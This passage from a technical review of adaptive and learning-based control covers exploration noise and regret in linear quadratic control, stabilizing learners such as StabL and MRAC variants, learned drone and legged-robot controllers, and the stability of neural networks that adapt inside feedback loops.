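Most usable designs start from the cautious controller and keep it from turning off. DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025) lists four ways to do this: limit the uncertainty, extend the cost function, expand it in a series, or add a perturbation to the input.

The last row of the table is an example of an extended cost function. Wittenmark's *Adaptive dual control* (2002) specifies that the added term must measure the quality of the parameter estimates and depend on the input about to be chosen, since otherwise it would not change the choice. The designer has to set the term's weight. In the example, a weight of two makes the next step slightly worse than doing nothing but cuts the variance by 42 per cent.

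Klenske and Hennig revived a series expansion that Tse and Bar-Shalom published in 1973. The controller first plans a trajectory as if its mean estimates were correct. It then uses a quadratic function to approximate the loss from uncertainty around that trajectory, including the effect of future measurements. It repeats both calculations for different values of the current input and chooses the one with the lowest total loss. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Dual Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2019) simplifies the problem differently, by planning for future learning only in the first part of the horizon and then using what was learned without exploring further.

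Adding a perturbation requires no planning. To Rohrs and colleagues, it appeared to be the only way to counter drift under a sinusoidal disturbance, and the perturbation had to be strong enough to swamp the disturbance. In his commentary, Åström suggested switching adaptation off instead when the data are poor. In the bursting example, freezing h whenever |y| is below 0.15 would stop the cycle, because the output never exceeds 0.1 during the quiet period. But a frozen controller also misses any change in the plant during that period, which is Tsakalis's objection to the dead zone. Probing detects such changes early, but it continuously disturbs the output by a small amount.

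### The price of exploration noise

Machine-learning theorists have calculated this price for the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a linear plant with a quadratic cost. In the scalar case the plant is

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t),

where w is random noise, and the controller pays x² + u² at each step. If a and b are known, the best policy is u = kx with a fixed gain k. For a = b = 1 and noise of variance 1, that gain is −0.618 and the average cost is 1.618 per step. Regret is the extra cost a controller pays, over T steps, because it has to learn a and b.

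Under the optimal policy u = kx, the plant becomes x(t+1) = (a + bk)x(t) + w(t), so the data determine only a + bk, not a and b separately. This leaves a line of possible parameters, as a constant command does in MRAC. For example, a plant with a = 1.618 and b = 2 would behave the same way at k = −0.618, although its own optimal gain is −0.70.

The usual remedy is to add noise to the input, so that u = kx + v, where v is independent random noise with variance s². In the example, this adds 2.618 s² to the cost at each step. The noise provides information about position along the line, and the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the sum of all the s² so far. Because k minimizes the cost, a small error in the gain raises the cost only in proportion to the square of the error.

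If s² falls as t^(−p), with p between 0 and 1, the noise adds a total loss of about T^(1−p) over T steps. The accumulated information after t steps grows as t^(1−p), so the loss per step from wrong gains falls as t^(p−1) and adds up to about T^p. The larger of the two totals is smallest at p = 1/2, where both are proportional to √T.

With s² = t^(−1/2), the noise in the example adds about 520 to the total cost over 10,000 steps, or 3 per cent of the optimal cost. Over a million steps it adds about 5,200, or 0.3 per cent. Noise with a constant variance of 1 would more than double the cost for as long as it ran. Control theorists had used excitation that fades with time well before this work. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace it to Guo and Chen in 1991.

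Earlier bounds were weaker. If an analysis shows only that the extra cost is proportional to the error rather than its square, the same balance gives p = 1/3 and a regret of T^(2/3). *Reinforcement Learning with Fast Stabilization in Linear Dynamical Systems* (Lale, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2022) attributes this rate to Dean and colleagues in 2018, and the improvement to √T to Mania and colleagues in 2019.

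In general, no algorithm can improve on √T regret, as we can see from two plants on the line whose values of b differ by T^(−1/4). To tell them apart, the controller must deviate from u = kx until the squared deviations add up to about √T, which adds regret of the same order. If it does not tell them apart, its gain is wrong by about T^(−1/4) for at least one of them, which adds about T^(−1/2) to the regret per step and again about √T in total.

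The argument needs three assumptions. First, both a and b must be unknown. If b is known, normal operation provides enough data to estimate a, because the noise w keeps x moving. The variance of the estimate then falls as 1/t, and the total regret grows only as the logarithm of T. Second, the noise w must persist, since two or three noise-free measurements would otherwise determine the plant. Third, the controller must perform well on every plant near the true one, because a controller with the right gain built in has no regret on its own plant.

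Both the √T method and the lower bound assume the plant has the form the designer expects. Independent noise spreads its power evenly over all frequencies up to half the sampling rate. On a plant like Rohrs's, much of that power could fall at frequencies where unmodeled lag distorts the response. Both sides of the Rohrs dispute wanted strong excitation at low frequencies instead.

### Stabilizing first and optimizing afterwards

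Many of the √T results also assume that the controller starts with a gain that stabilizes the plant. Without one, the state may grow while the controller explores. A state that grows by 10 per cent per step becomes almost 14,000 times larger in 100 steps, and the cost grows with the square of the state.

StabL, an algorithm by Lale and colleagues, handles this with extra noise at the start. It keeps a set of models consistent with the data and acts on the one with the lowest achievable cost, a strategy called optimism. Optimism alone explores mainly where the cost looks promising, and early on it can leave directions that matter for stability unexplored. StabL therefore adds random noise to all inputs, equally strong in each, for a fixed initial period. The variance of this noise is proportional to that of the plant's own noise. After that period, StabL's gains stabilize the plant with high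 probability, and it stops adding noise and explores through optimism alone.

StabL also limits how often it changes its gain, because switching rapidly between gains can make the state grow even if each gain would stabilize the plant on its own. It changes the gain only after a minimum number of steps has passed and a measure of its accumulated data has doubled.

The regret is again of order √T, but with a much smaller constant than in earlier work without a stabilizing start. The earlier bound contained the factor (n + d)^(n + d), where n is the number of states and d the number of inputs. This factor is 46,656 for four states and two inputs, and ten billion when n + d is ten. StabL's factor grows only polynomially. In simulations, StabL's regret was orders of magnitude lower than that of existing methods that learn from scratch. The designer must supply upper bounds on the size of the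 plant's parameters and on how hard it is to stabilize. Lale and colleagues suggest starting with conservative bounds and adjusting them if the state grows, so a bad choice may be discovered only while the controller is running on the plant.

StabL still needs exploration to reach stability. Fisher and Annaswamy (2026), in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, return to MRAC to separate stabilization from learning. They prove that an update rule combining normalization with projection keeps the loop stable under random noise for any bounded command, without excitation or a stabilizing initial gain. The controller learns over long periods with a fixed reference model, and it changes the model between periods to approach the optimal LQR behaviour. A sum of sinusoids supplies the excitation for learning.

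The method has a regret bound that holds with high probability and is comparable to earlier bounds. In simulations, its regret matched that of existing methods when they had a stabilizing initial gain and enough exploration, and was much lower when either was missing. Unlike independent noise, the sinusoids also let the designer choose the frequencies.

Stability without excitation requires a return to the assumptions of the 1970s. The controller must measure the full state, the inputs must be able to cancel the uncertainty, and the designer must know bounds on the parameters. If each input acts on its own channel, the designer must also know the sign of every input gain. Fisher and Annaswamy note that many physical systems satisfy the cancellation condition in continuous time. After sampling with a small step Δt, the part that the inputs cannot cancel is only of order Δt². Their proof assumes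 that this part is exactly zero and does not cover fast poles missing from the model. A loop that is stable under these assumptions could still drift on a plant that violates them.

### When a neighbour is probing too

So far, the only deliberate experiments in the loop have been the controller's own. Now suppose that two controllers act on coupled plants, and that each sees only its own input and output. In the simplest case, the first plant's output is

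y₁ = b₁u₁ + c u₂ + noise,

where c is the strength of the coupling. Controller 1 estimates b₁ by comparing y₁ with its own probe. To controller 1, everything in c u₂ is a disturbance.

The disturbance directly raises the second plant's LQR cost. If the first controller's probe also reaches a second copy of the LQR plant above, scaled by 0.5, each unit of probe variance adds 2.618 per step to the first plant's cost and 0.40 to the second's. The first controller's regret does not include this additional 15 per cent, so a probe chosen to minimize that regret is somewhat too large for the two plants together.

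Neighbouring probes also blur each other's measurements. If both probes are independent noise of variance s², and the ordinary noise has variance σ², then after N measurements the estimate of b₁ has a variance of about

(σ² + c²s²)/(N s²) = σ²/(N s²) + c²/N.

A single controller can make its error arbitrarily small by probing harder. When two controllers both probe harder, the second term, which comes from the neighbour's probe, remains. Taking turns removes that term but leaves each controller with half the measurements, for a variance of 2σ²/(N s²). Taking turns is therefore better when c²s² exceeds σ², meaning the neighbour's probe is the larger source of noise.

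With enough measurements, the effect of an independent probe from another controller averages out, but a correlated probe biases the estimate. If u₂ has the same variance as u₁ and correlation ρ with it, the estimate of b₁ converges to b₁ + cρ. Two controllers from the same supplier might well use the same sinusoid or sequence of random numbers, which would make ρ equal to one. With b₁ = 1 and c = −0.6, controller 1 would then settle on an estimate of 0.4 and, under certainty equivalence, apply inputs 2.5 times as large as they should be. With c = −1.2, the estimate would have the wrong sign. This is a physical instance of Tsakalis's construction, in which the disturbance is proportional to the input. Using different frequencies for the two probes would remove the correlation, but someone has to assign those frequencies.

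Correlation can also arise from feedback when the probes themselves are independent. Suppose the second plant obeys y₂ = u₂ + c u₁ and its controller applies u₂ = −g y₂. Controller 2 then responds to controller 1's probe, and the gain that controller 1 measures is

b₁ − c² g/(1 + g).

With b₁ = 1 and c = 0.6, this falls from 1 to 0.71 when g rises from 0 to 4. The lower value is correct for the first plant as long as g stays at 4. If controller 2 is also adapting, g changes, and controller 1's older data no longer describe the plant it is controlling.

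A neighbour's probe can also supply excitation, though less often than the integral condition suggests. If the probe adds a small sinusoid to y in the first-order MRAC loop with a constant command, y and r are no longer proportional, so the pair is persistently exciting. But the sinusoid also appears in the tracking error, where it acts like the output disturbance in Rohrs's simulations, and k_y drifts downwards.

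In the LQR example, a neighbouring controller's random probe does not improve controller 1's estimate if controller 1 cannot measure the probe. With u = kx, controller 1 can estimate only the pole p = a + bk, and after N steps the variance of that estimate is about (1 − p²)/N, whatever the strength of the noise driving x. The unmeasured probe increases the signal and the error in equal proportion. If the neighbour sends controller 1 the probe's value as it applies it, controller 1 can account for the probe's effect, and only the signal increases. A probe that contributes three times the variance of the ordinary noise would then cut the number of measurements needed by a factor of four. To separate a from b, controller 1 would still have to vary its own gain or add its own probe.

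## Which learned controllers adapt while they operate

Parameter drift and bursting happen only in controllers that change themselves in response to their own measurements, and many learned controllers don't. Engineers often use reinforcement learning to train a policy, a neural network that turns measurements into control signals. The network tries actions in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to increase a numerical reward. The engineers then copy the finished weights to the machine, where they stay constant. Other designs keep changing after installation, some much faster than others. Robotics papers call both kinds "adaptive", so the word doesn't reliably indicate which of the old failures could occur.

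| Controller | What changes during operation | Pace in the examples below |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no memory | nothing | none |
| Fixed weights with memory | an internal estimate of the plant | ten times a second or faster |
| Adaptive last layer | a dozen linear coefficients | 50 times a second |
| Reinforcement learning on the plant | all the weights | up to every control step |
| Retraining on operating data | all the weights | once a day |

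### Fixed weights and no memory

A memoryless policy applies the same function to the current measurements at every step. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) describes an earlier racing policy of this kind that flew two quadrotors with thrust-to-weight ratios of about 5.8 and 11.0. To make one policy work on several machines, engineers vary the mass, friction and motor strength in the simulator during training, a method called domain randomization. A memoryless policy trained this way is cautious because it has to avoid any action that would crash the weakest quadrotor in the training range, even on a quadrotor that could perform it safely.

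If a network's weights are fixed during operation, they can't drift, but the loop can still become unstable in the ordinary way. Near an operating point, a smooth network acts like a fixed set of gains, so the classical gain and phase margins apply. The motor loop at the beginning had a gain margin of 2.4 at k = 10. If a network had learned that gain and someone installed a motor three times as strong, the loop would become unstable without any change in the weights.

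Vernade and colleagues simulated a milder case. They trained a policy to run with a simulated two-legged robot, the Half-Cheetah, and then halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might do. The robot's performance dropped drastically. But such a failure shows up as soon as the plant changes. If the plant stays constant, a fixed policy has no slowly drifting parameters that could make it fail weeks after a successful test.

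### Fixed weights with an estimate of the plant

A policy can also infer the plant's properties while it runs, without changing its weights. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) does this for the A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg, using a method called Rapid Motor Adaptation. The walking policy runs 100 times a second and receives the robot's state, the policy's previous action and eight numbers that summarize friction, payload, motor strength and terrain. In the simulator, another network computes these numbers from the true properties. Those properties are unknown on the real robot, so an adaptation module estimates the eight numbers about ten times a second from the last half second of states and actions.

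Kumar and colleagues trained the module on walks in which the policy used the module's faulty estimates, so the module learned from stumbles as well as good steps. On the robot, the policy sets only the desired joint positions, and a controller with fixed gains turns them into motor torques.

The robot crossed sand, mud and tall vegetation without a failure, and it managed the stairs on a hiking trail in 70 per cent of trials. It crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90 per cent of runs. In one of those runs, two of the module's estimates changed when the feet began to slip and did not change back while the surface remained slippery. The robot carried up to 12 kg on its back with the module on, whereas with the module off it rarely fell but could not walk with more than 8 kg. The indoor comparisons used only five trials each, but a larger simulated test gave similar results. In that test, RMA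 succeeded in 73.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 62.4 per cent for a policy that relied on domain randomization and 76.2 per cent for one that received the true properties.

Kumar and colleagues point out that the eight numbers do not have to be correct as long as they lead to the right action, since several physical properties can have the same effect. MRAC can likewise track well with the wrong gains.

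A controller with fixed weights can still drift if its memory can accumulate errors indefinitely. If we treat k as internal state, the one-gain controller with dk/dt = x² has a fixed formula, but it still fails after 45 minutes. RMA's module computes each estimate afresh from half a second of data, so the estimates stay bounded if the states and actions do. Other policies use recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. Many of these networks keep each component of that state between −1 and 1. Like projection, this limit bounds the state but does not stop it from settling at a value where the loop performs badly or is unstable.

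A short memory prevents slow accumulation but makes an estimate easy to mislead. Suppose that

x(t+1) = x(t) + b u(t) + d,

and that a fixed formula estimates b by dividing the last change in x by the last input. With b = 1 and d = 0.1, an input of −2 changes x by −1.9, and the estimate is 0.95. An input of −0.2 changes x by only −0.1, so the estimate is 0.5, and a certainty-equivalent controller would make its next input twice as large as it should be. This is the weak-excitation problem that Tsakalis described, but it arises within one step and goes away when larger inputs return. A trained network can learn to discount uninformative data if its training included similar disturbances.

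Several newer drone policies adapt in this way. Eschmann and colleagues trained 1,000 policies, each for a different simulated quadrotor, and then trained one recurrent network with 2,084 parameters to imitate them all. The network flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg and adjusted to each within milliseconds. In *MAVEN* (2026), one policy flew the same track three times without landing as the drone's mass changed, and coped with increases of up to 66.7 per cent. *Adaptive Aerial Loco-Manipulation Policy Learning via LLM-Assisted Proactive Task Generation* (2026) reports a hovering error of 3.2 cm for a drone with a moving arm, compared with 15.6 cm for a conventional proportional-integral-derivative controller.

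In these systems, the range of plants in the training simulator plays the role of the classical assumptions about plant order and gain sign. A policy can still work outside that range. RMA trained with payloads of up to 6 kg and carried twice that, and Eschmann and colleagues' policy flew a quadrotor whose thrust-to-weight ratio was more than twice the highest in training. But neither result lets an engineer calculate in advance how far outside the range a policy will keep working.

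Performance over long flights is harder to test. Eschmann and colleagues note that recurrent networks are difficult to train on sequences longer than 100 to 200 steps, which would be one to two seconds at 100 steps per second. They therefore also tested their policy on sequences longer than those in training. Rohrs's fourth run appeared stable for most of its roughly eight minutes, so such a test can show only that a policy works on flights about as long as the test.

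### An adaptive last layer

Neural-Fly comes much closer to MRAC. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, trained a network on 12 minutes of flight data from six wind speeds. Its outputs, φ, describe how aerodynamic forces depend on the drone's motion. The network stays fixed in flight. The controller multiplies its outputs by a vector of coefficients a, and the product φa estimates the force of the wind. A loop that runs 50 times a second updates only the coefficients:

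da/dt = −λa − Pφᵀ(φa − y)/R + Pφᵀs.

Here y is the measured force, s is a tracking error that combines position and velocity, R reflects the measurement noise, and P is the adaptation gain. The first term is leakage at a rate λ. The middle term corrects the coefficients when the estimated force differs from the measured force, and the last term is the MRAC rule.

O'Connell and colleagues prove that the tracking error shrinks exponentially to a bounded region, even without persistent excitation. The region grows with the network's error, the sensor noise, how fast the wind changes, and λ times the size of the coefficients. Leakage usually adds a term like this last one, which remains even if the wind is constant and the network is perfect. They also limit how steeply the network's outputs can change with its inputs, and warn that simply joining a parameter estimator to a controller can make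 the loop unstable.

The gain P adjusts itself, and it shows another old trade-off. For a single coefficient,

dP/dt = −2λP + Q − φ²P²/R,

where Q reflects how fast the designer expects conditions to change. As an illustration, take λ = 0.01 and Q = R = 1. While φ = 1, P settles near 1. If φ stays at zero for several minutes, P climbs towards 50. When φ returns to 1, adaptation is at first about 50 times as fast as before, and most of the excess disappears within a second. O'Connell and colleagues value this because the drone responds quickly when a new feature of the network becomes active. Fast adaptation also uses up delay margin, however, and they measured a delay of 15 to 30 milliseconds from computing and communication alone. Without leakage, P would grow without limit while φ was zero.

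Their theorem treats the commanded force as acting on the drone immediately. In the experiments, a separate fixed controller first had to tilt the drone to produce that force. The tilting and the delay are unmodeled dynamics, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the drone used in the experiments.

The flights themselves went well. The drone followed a figure-eight course in a wind tunnel, with these mean position errors in centimetres:

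| Wind (m/s) | Fixed controller with integral term | L1 control | Adaptive force estimate without the network | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 11.1 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 11.2 | 8.7 |

In the strongest wind, about twice the highest speed in the training data, the adaptive force estimate alone roughly halved the error of the fixed controller. Adding the learned network reduced the remaining error by about a fifth, so most of the improvement came from adaptation. A network trained on data from a different drone did almost as well, with an error of 9.4 cm.

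Vernade and colleagues combined learning and MRAC differently to help the simulated Half-Cheetah after its joints had lost damping. The fixed policy now chose joint angles, and MRAC below it adjusted one feedback gain for each joint. The robot's performance recovered, but even in simulation the method needed two of the classical precautions, a slow adaptation rate (10⁻⁷) to avoid instability and a hard limit on the gain. The contacts between the robot and the ground also made the usual tracking error too large to be useful, so they replaced it with a one-step prediction error and gave up the theoretical guarantee.

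A controller can also learn linear coefficients that describe something outside the plant. *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics* (Navsalkar, Zhou and Tzoumas, 2026) describes a small drone that follows a moving target. Several predictors updated their coefficients online to forecast the target's path, and the controller used the predictor that had recently worked best. The drone's own dynamics were known. If the target does not react to the drone, the drone's actions do not affect the data, so wrong coefficients cause poor tracking but cannot drift through the feedback loop. A target that evades the drone would restore that loop. The performance guarantee assumes that the states of the drone and the target stay bounded, which is what a classical stability proof has to establish.

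### Reinforcement learning on the running plant

In 2022, O'Connell and colleagues advised against adapting a whole network in flight. They wrote that onboard computers could not do it as fast as the feedback loop runs, and that the result might be unpredictable enough to make the loop unstable. The network on NASA's F-15 changed in flight, but it only corrected a fixed controller. Reinforcement learning on the plant, by contrast, can change the entire policy.

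Actor-critic algorithms are a common type of controller that learns while it operates. One network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts the reward that will follow. The version that Vernade and colleagues describe stores up to 100,000 past transitions and, at every step, updates both networks using 256 of them drawn at random. The simulated Half-Cheetah needed about 200,000 steps to learn to run. At 100 steps per second, that would take about 33 minutes of trial and error on a real machine.

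The actor's exploration noise provides excitation, as a probing signal does in adaptive control. But the algorithm has no counterpart to adaptive control's stability argument, because it increases expected reward, and that objective does not keep the signals bounded during learning. Vernade and colleagues add that engineers can encode safety in the reward, but the policy may still behave unsafely while it learns.

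The critic can also fail without a disturbance or a lag. Suppose it has one weight w and predicts a value of w in state A and 2w in state B. A leads to B, then the run ends, and every reward is zero, so the correct weight is zero. If the algorithm counts 90 per cent of the next state's value, an update at A moves the prediction from w towards 1.8w. This raises a positive w by 0.8αw, where α is the learning rate. An update at B lowers it by 4αw. When both states appear equally often in the data, w shrinks to zero, but when A appears more than five times as often as B, w grows without limit. Standard algorithms learn from stored data collected by earlier policies, and that data can have this kind of imbalance. Vernade and colleagues note that the mismatch between the stored data and the current policy can produce poor policies, although large networks may suffer less from it, and that the critic's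 update rule can diverge with neural networks.

Learning by trial can also be too slow to help. Kumar and colleagues tested a method that keeps the walking policy's weights fixed and tunes its eight numbers from trial runs. While the simulated conditions kept changing, the method used 40,000 samples and succeeded in 41.7 per cent of episodes, compared with 52.1 per cent for the same policy without any adaptation.

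*Learning on the Fly* (2025) reports much faster learning on real quadrotors. Its method updates the policy's weights during flight and avoids most of the trial and error by differentiating through a simulator to compute how each weight affects the result. A hovering drone compensated for a diagonal wind after two or three updates. On a larger drone, another policy followed a figure-eight course badly at first but improved after a few updates. Because the method uses a model to turn flight data into a new policy, it is closer to indirect adaptation than to learning by trial, and the simulator's accuracy limits the quality of the updates. These tests showed quick correction but included far too few updates to reveal slow drift.

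Gaudio and colleagues match the classical repairs with similar techniques in machine learning: leakage with a penalty on large weights, the dead zone with stopping training early, and projection with gradient descent inside a fixed set. The formulas are similar, but their purposes usually differ. Early stopping prevents a network from fitting the noise in a stored data set, and an engineer can check the result before using it. A dead zone operates while the plant is running, and its width has to allow for future disturbances.

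### Retraining every day

The best-documented industrial system changes much more slowly. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane on two chiller plants, one at a university and the other in a mixed-use building. Every five minutes, the controller chose 12 settings, such as temperature targets and which machines to run. It compared up to 100,000 possible combinations of settings, using a group of neural networks to predict the energy use of each and 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits. The system retrained these networks every day on all the data collected so far.

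The controller considered only actions within fixed limits. It discarded those that might break a constraint, using a wider margin when the networks disagreed more. The building's own management system then checked the chosen action and could change it or switch back to the ordinary rule-based controller. Engineers also made manual adjustments. To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the two controllers. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use building.

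The networks stay fixed for 288 decisions between rounds of retraining. Most fast plant dynamics should die out in that time, so the kind of phase lag that destabilized Rohrs's loop is unlikely to cause failure. Retraining still closes a slow feedback loop, because each controller produces the data from which its successor learns.

A deliberately simple example shows how this loop could become unstable. Let the error on a given day be

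y = bu + c,

where u is the setting and c is an unknown offset. Each night, software estimates c from that day's data, using an assumed value B for b, and chooses the setting that should make y zero. The next day's error is then 1 − b/B times the previous one. If the true effect is 2.2 times the assumed one, the factor is −1.2. The error changes sign every day and grows sixfold in ten days, although the setting never changes during a day.

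Retraining on all past data fixes this. If the estimate of c is the average over all days, the data from day n have a weight of 1/n and the factor becomes 1 − 2.2/n, so the error shrinks toward zero. But adaptation slows as data accumulate. Even if B is correct, half of the error caused by a jump in c on day 300 would remain on day 600. The amount of past data used for retraining therefore sets the adaptation rate. Luo and colleagues' networks have 62 inputs and can respond immediately to changes that sensors measure, but wear that no sensor records could take a long time to affect a model trained on the full history.

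Like earlier adaptive controllers, the cooling controller needs excitation. It normally penalizes actions for which its networks' predictions differ, but with a small probability it explores by favouring those actions, provided they pass the same constraint checks. This alternation between caution and probing serves the same purpose as Feldbaum's dual control, without the heavy computation that exact dual control requires. The days under the ordinary controller were meant to measure the savings, but they may also have supplied useful contrasting data.

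### Field use and laboratory tests

The walking and flying systems above are research demonstrations, some of them outdoors. The cooling controller ran in occupied buildings, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The survey also does not count the cooling of Google's own data centres as reinforcement learning unless a public primary source confirms it. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, write that their core algorithm is similar to the one used in those data centres. This partly meets the survey's condition, but "similar" does not establish how often the data-centre version retrained.

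*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists further uses outside the laboratory. They include four gas turbines, where learning reduces emissions and the need for seasonal tuning, and cooling at sites of the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS. In 2020, learned controllers took over heating and ventilation in a 15,000 m² commercial building in Northern Europe. These examples are stronger evidence that industry accepts learned controllers than that it lets them keep learning, because the same descriptions would fit a policy that engineers trained once and then froze.

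## Stability of neural networks that learn inside the control loop

Neural-Fly adjusts a dozen coefficients on top of a fixed network, while actor-critic methods adjust every weight. The stability argument of the 1970s applies to Neural-Fly almost unchanged, with the same weakness.

### Approximation error in place of a disturbance

Suppose the plant is

dx/dt = f(x) + u,

where f is a force that the designer cannot write down, such as friction or drag, and the controller should hold x at zero. Let φ(x) be the list of outputs of a network's last hidden layer. These functions can come from earlier training, or they can be random, as in the target predictors that Navsalkar and colleagues used on small drones. The unknown force is then

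f(x) = Wᵀφ(x) + ε(x),

where W contains the output weights that fit f best over some range of states, and ε is the approximation error that remains. The controller does not know W, so it uses its current weights w:

u = −a x − wᵀφ(x), with a > 0.

The closed loop becomes

dx/dt = −a x − (w − W)ᵀφ(x) + ε(x).

As in the first-order case, take V = x²/2 + |w − W|²/2γ. The term containing w − W cancels if the update rule is

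dw/dt = γ x φ(x),

which leaves

dV/dt = −a x² + x ε(x).

This is the MRAC rule with the approximation error ε in place of the disturbance d, so ε can make the weights drift in the same way.

A small example shows the drift without any noise or outside disturbance. A network of tanh units without biases outputs zero at x = 0, whatever its weights. Let f(x) = tanh x + 0.2 and let the network have the single function φ(x) = tanh x, with a = γ = 1. The best weight is w = 1, which leaves an approximation error of 0.2. Starting there, the state settles near 0.2/w and the weight rises at about 0.04/w² per second. If the control signal also passes through two lags of 0.1 seconds, the loop becomes unstable once w exceeds 15.2, after about eight hours.

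A bias weight would remove this error, because the network could then match f at any single state. An error would persist only if x kept moving, because one set of weights would then have to fit f over a range of states. But at a constant set point, many combinations of weights match f equally well, and a small disturbance can push the weights from one such combination to another, as it did with Rohrs's two gains.

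Some popular training methods could speed up the drift. Gaudio and colleagues compare the normalization used in adaptive control, which divides by the size of the signals φ, with methods such as Adam, which divide by the recent size of the gradient. In the example, the drift slows because x tanh x shrinks as w grows. Adam would cancel most of that shrinkage, so w would rise at a nearly constant rate. At 0.01 per second, w would reach 15.2 in 24 minutes.

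A wider network also adapts faster at the same γ. If each of p hidden units outputs about 1, the network's output changes at a rate of γpx. For a = 1, the loop behaves like the integral controller with γp in place of γ, so its delay margin falls from about 1/γ seconds to about 1/(γp) seconds. With γ = 1, the margin is about 0.1 seconds for ten units and about one millisecond for a thousand. A designer who widens the network to reduce ε therefore also has to lower γ.

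Dead zones, leakage and projection work as before, with a bound on ε replacing the bound on the disturbance. In the example, a dead zone of 0.02 would stop w at 10. But the settings are harder to choose. An engineer can often estimate a reasonable range for a physical gain, but a network's weights usually have no physical meaning to base a range on. Data also show the size of ε only at the states they cover.

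### Error bounds that hold only inside a set

Approximation theorems for neural networks apply on a compact set, which here means a closed and bounded range of states. On that set, a large enough network can approximate any continuous f to within any chosen error. The theorems give no error bound outside the set. A stability proof that uses the bound must therefore also show that the state stays inside the set. Otherwise it assumes that the state is bounded, which it was supposed to prove.

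The usual solution is to start with a small V. Suppose the bound on ε holds for |x| ≤ 2. The state cannot leave this range while V stays below 2. If x starts at zero with a weight error of 3 and γ = 1, V starts at 4.5 and the argument fails. With γ = 10, V starts at 0.45, which leaves some room for it to rise, but the faster adaptation reduces the delay margin. The designer also needs leakage or another repair to keep ε from later raising V past 2. The stability result is local even if the network's error within this range is tiny.

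Outside the set, the loop can fail abruptly. Suppose f(x) = x³, and the network matches it exactly for |x| ≤ 2 but stays at 8 or −8 beyond that range, as a network of saturating units might. If u = −5x minus the network's output, the state at x = 2 moves back toward zero at a rate of 10 per second. Past x = 2.8, the cubic term is larger than the control input, and the state grows. With the weights held fixed, a gust that pushed the state to 3 would send it to infinity in about 0.12 seconds, which is roughly how long an update rule would have to respond.

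### What is lost when the inner layers adapt

The cancellation in V works because the network's output is linear in the weights that adapt. The output is not linear in the inner weights, so adapting them as well breaks the cancellation. For example, a single unit w tanh(vx) behaves like wvx when x is small. Let both ideal weights be 1, and let p and q be the errors in w and v. If both weights follow the gradient version of the update rule, the cancellation leaves a term pq x² in dV/dt, which outweighs −a x² once pq exceeds a. This term is only 0.01x² when both errors are 0.1, but it grows to 4x² when both are 2. The proof therefore holds only if the weights start close to the ideal ones, even if the network can represent f perfectly.

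The ideal weights are not unique either. The unit computes the same function with w = v = 1 and with w = v = −1. Halfway between them, at w = v = 0, both gradients vanish and learning stops. A layer of eight tanh units has about ten million equivalent settings, because swapping units or reversing the signs of a unit's input and output weights leaves the layer's function unchanged. The Lyapunov function depends on the distance to one of these settings, but that distance no longer measures how well the network performs.

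### A controller that changes its own training data

These arguments follow one trajectory at a time. Galatolo and Lippi (2026), in *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*, instead follow the distribution of states μ, which describes what share of many copies of a noisy plant would be in each state if they all used the same controller. The controller's parameters θ determine how μ evolves. The distribution determines the average gradient G(μ, θ), which in turn changes θ.

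An equilibrium of the whole process has to satisfy two conditions:

- Under the controller θ*, the distribution μ* reproduces itself from one step to the next.
- The average gradient over that same distribution is zero, so G(μ*, θ*) = 0.

Training on stored data can reduce the gradient to zero over the distribution of that data. If the trained controller then drives the plant into other states, the gradient there may not be zero.

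For convergence, Galatolo and Lippi let the plant settle under each fixed θ and compute the average gradient on the settled distribution. They differentiate this gradient with respect to θ at the equilibrium. The resulting matrix is

J = H + F,

where H is the effect of changing the controller while the data stay the same, and F is the effect of the change in the data. With plain gradient descent, parameters and distribution both converge exponentially from nearby starting points if three conditions hold: every eigenvalue of J has a positive real part, the plant under θ* forgets its starting distribution exponentially, and the learning rate is small enough. The time to converge is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The theorem also requires the distribution and the gradient to respond smoothly to changes in θ, and it does not say in general how small the learning rate must be.

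Their test plant has one state:

x(t+1) = 1.05x + 0.15x³ + u + noise.

A fixed controller applies −0.25x, and a compensator with weights on 1, x, x² and x³ learns to cancel the cubic term, so the correct weights are 0, 0, 0 and 0.15. In most runs, Galatolo and Lippi averaged each update over 100,000 simulated copies of the plant. With a noise standard deviation of 0.18 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weights converged to the correct values. A weight penalty of 0.001, which acts like leakage, made the cubic weight settle at 0.124 instead of 0.15.

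They also removed the x³ function, so the compensator could not represent the cubic term. The weights still settled, with a weight of 0.112 on x. There, H was 0.150 and F was 0.215, so convergence was about 2.4 times as fast as a calculation with fixed data predicts. The feedback through the data helped here because a stronger gain pulled the states towards zero, where the cubic term matters less. In other systems, F could be negative and destabilize the learning.

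**Weak excitation.** When Galatolo and Lippi lowered the noise from 0.18 to 0.10, the states stayed closer to zero, where x³ is very small. The smallest eigenvalue of H varies as the sixth power of the noise level, so it fell about 34-fold. The estimated time constant for learning rose from 2,300 to 78,000 steps. After 40,000 steps the cubic weight had reached only 0.054. The controller performed well near zero, but its errors were large beyond ±0.5. These errors would have been hard to detect from its recorded performance, because the plant rarely reached those states.

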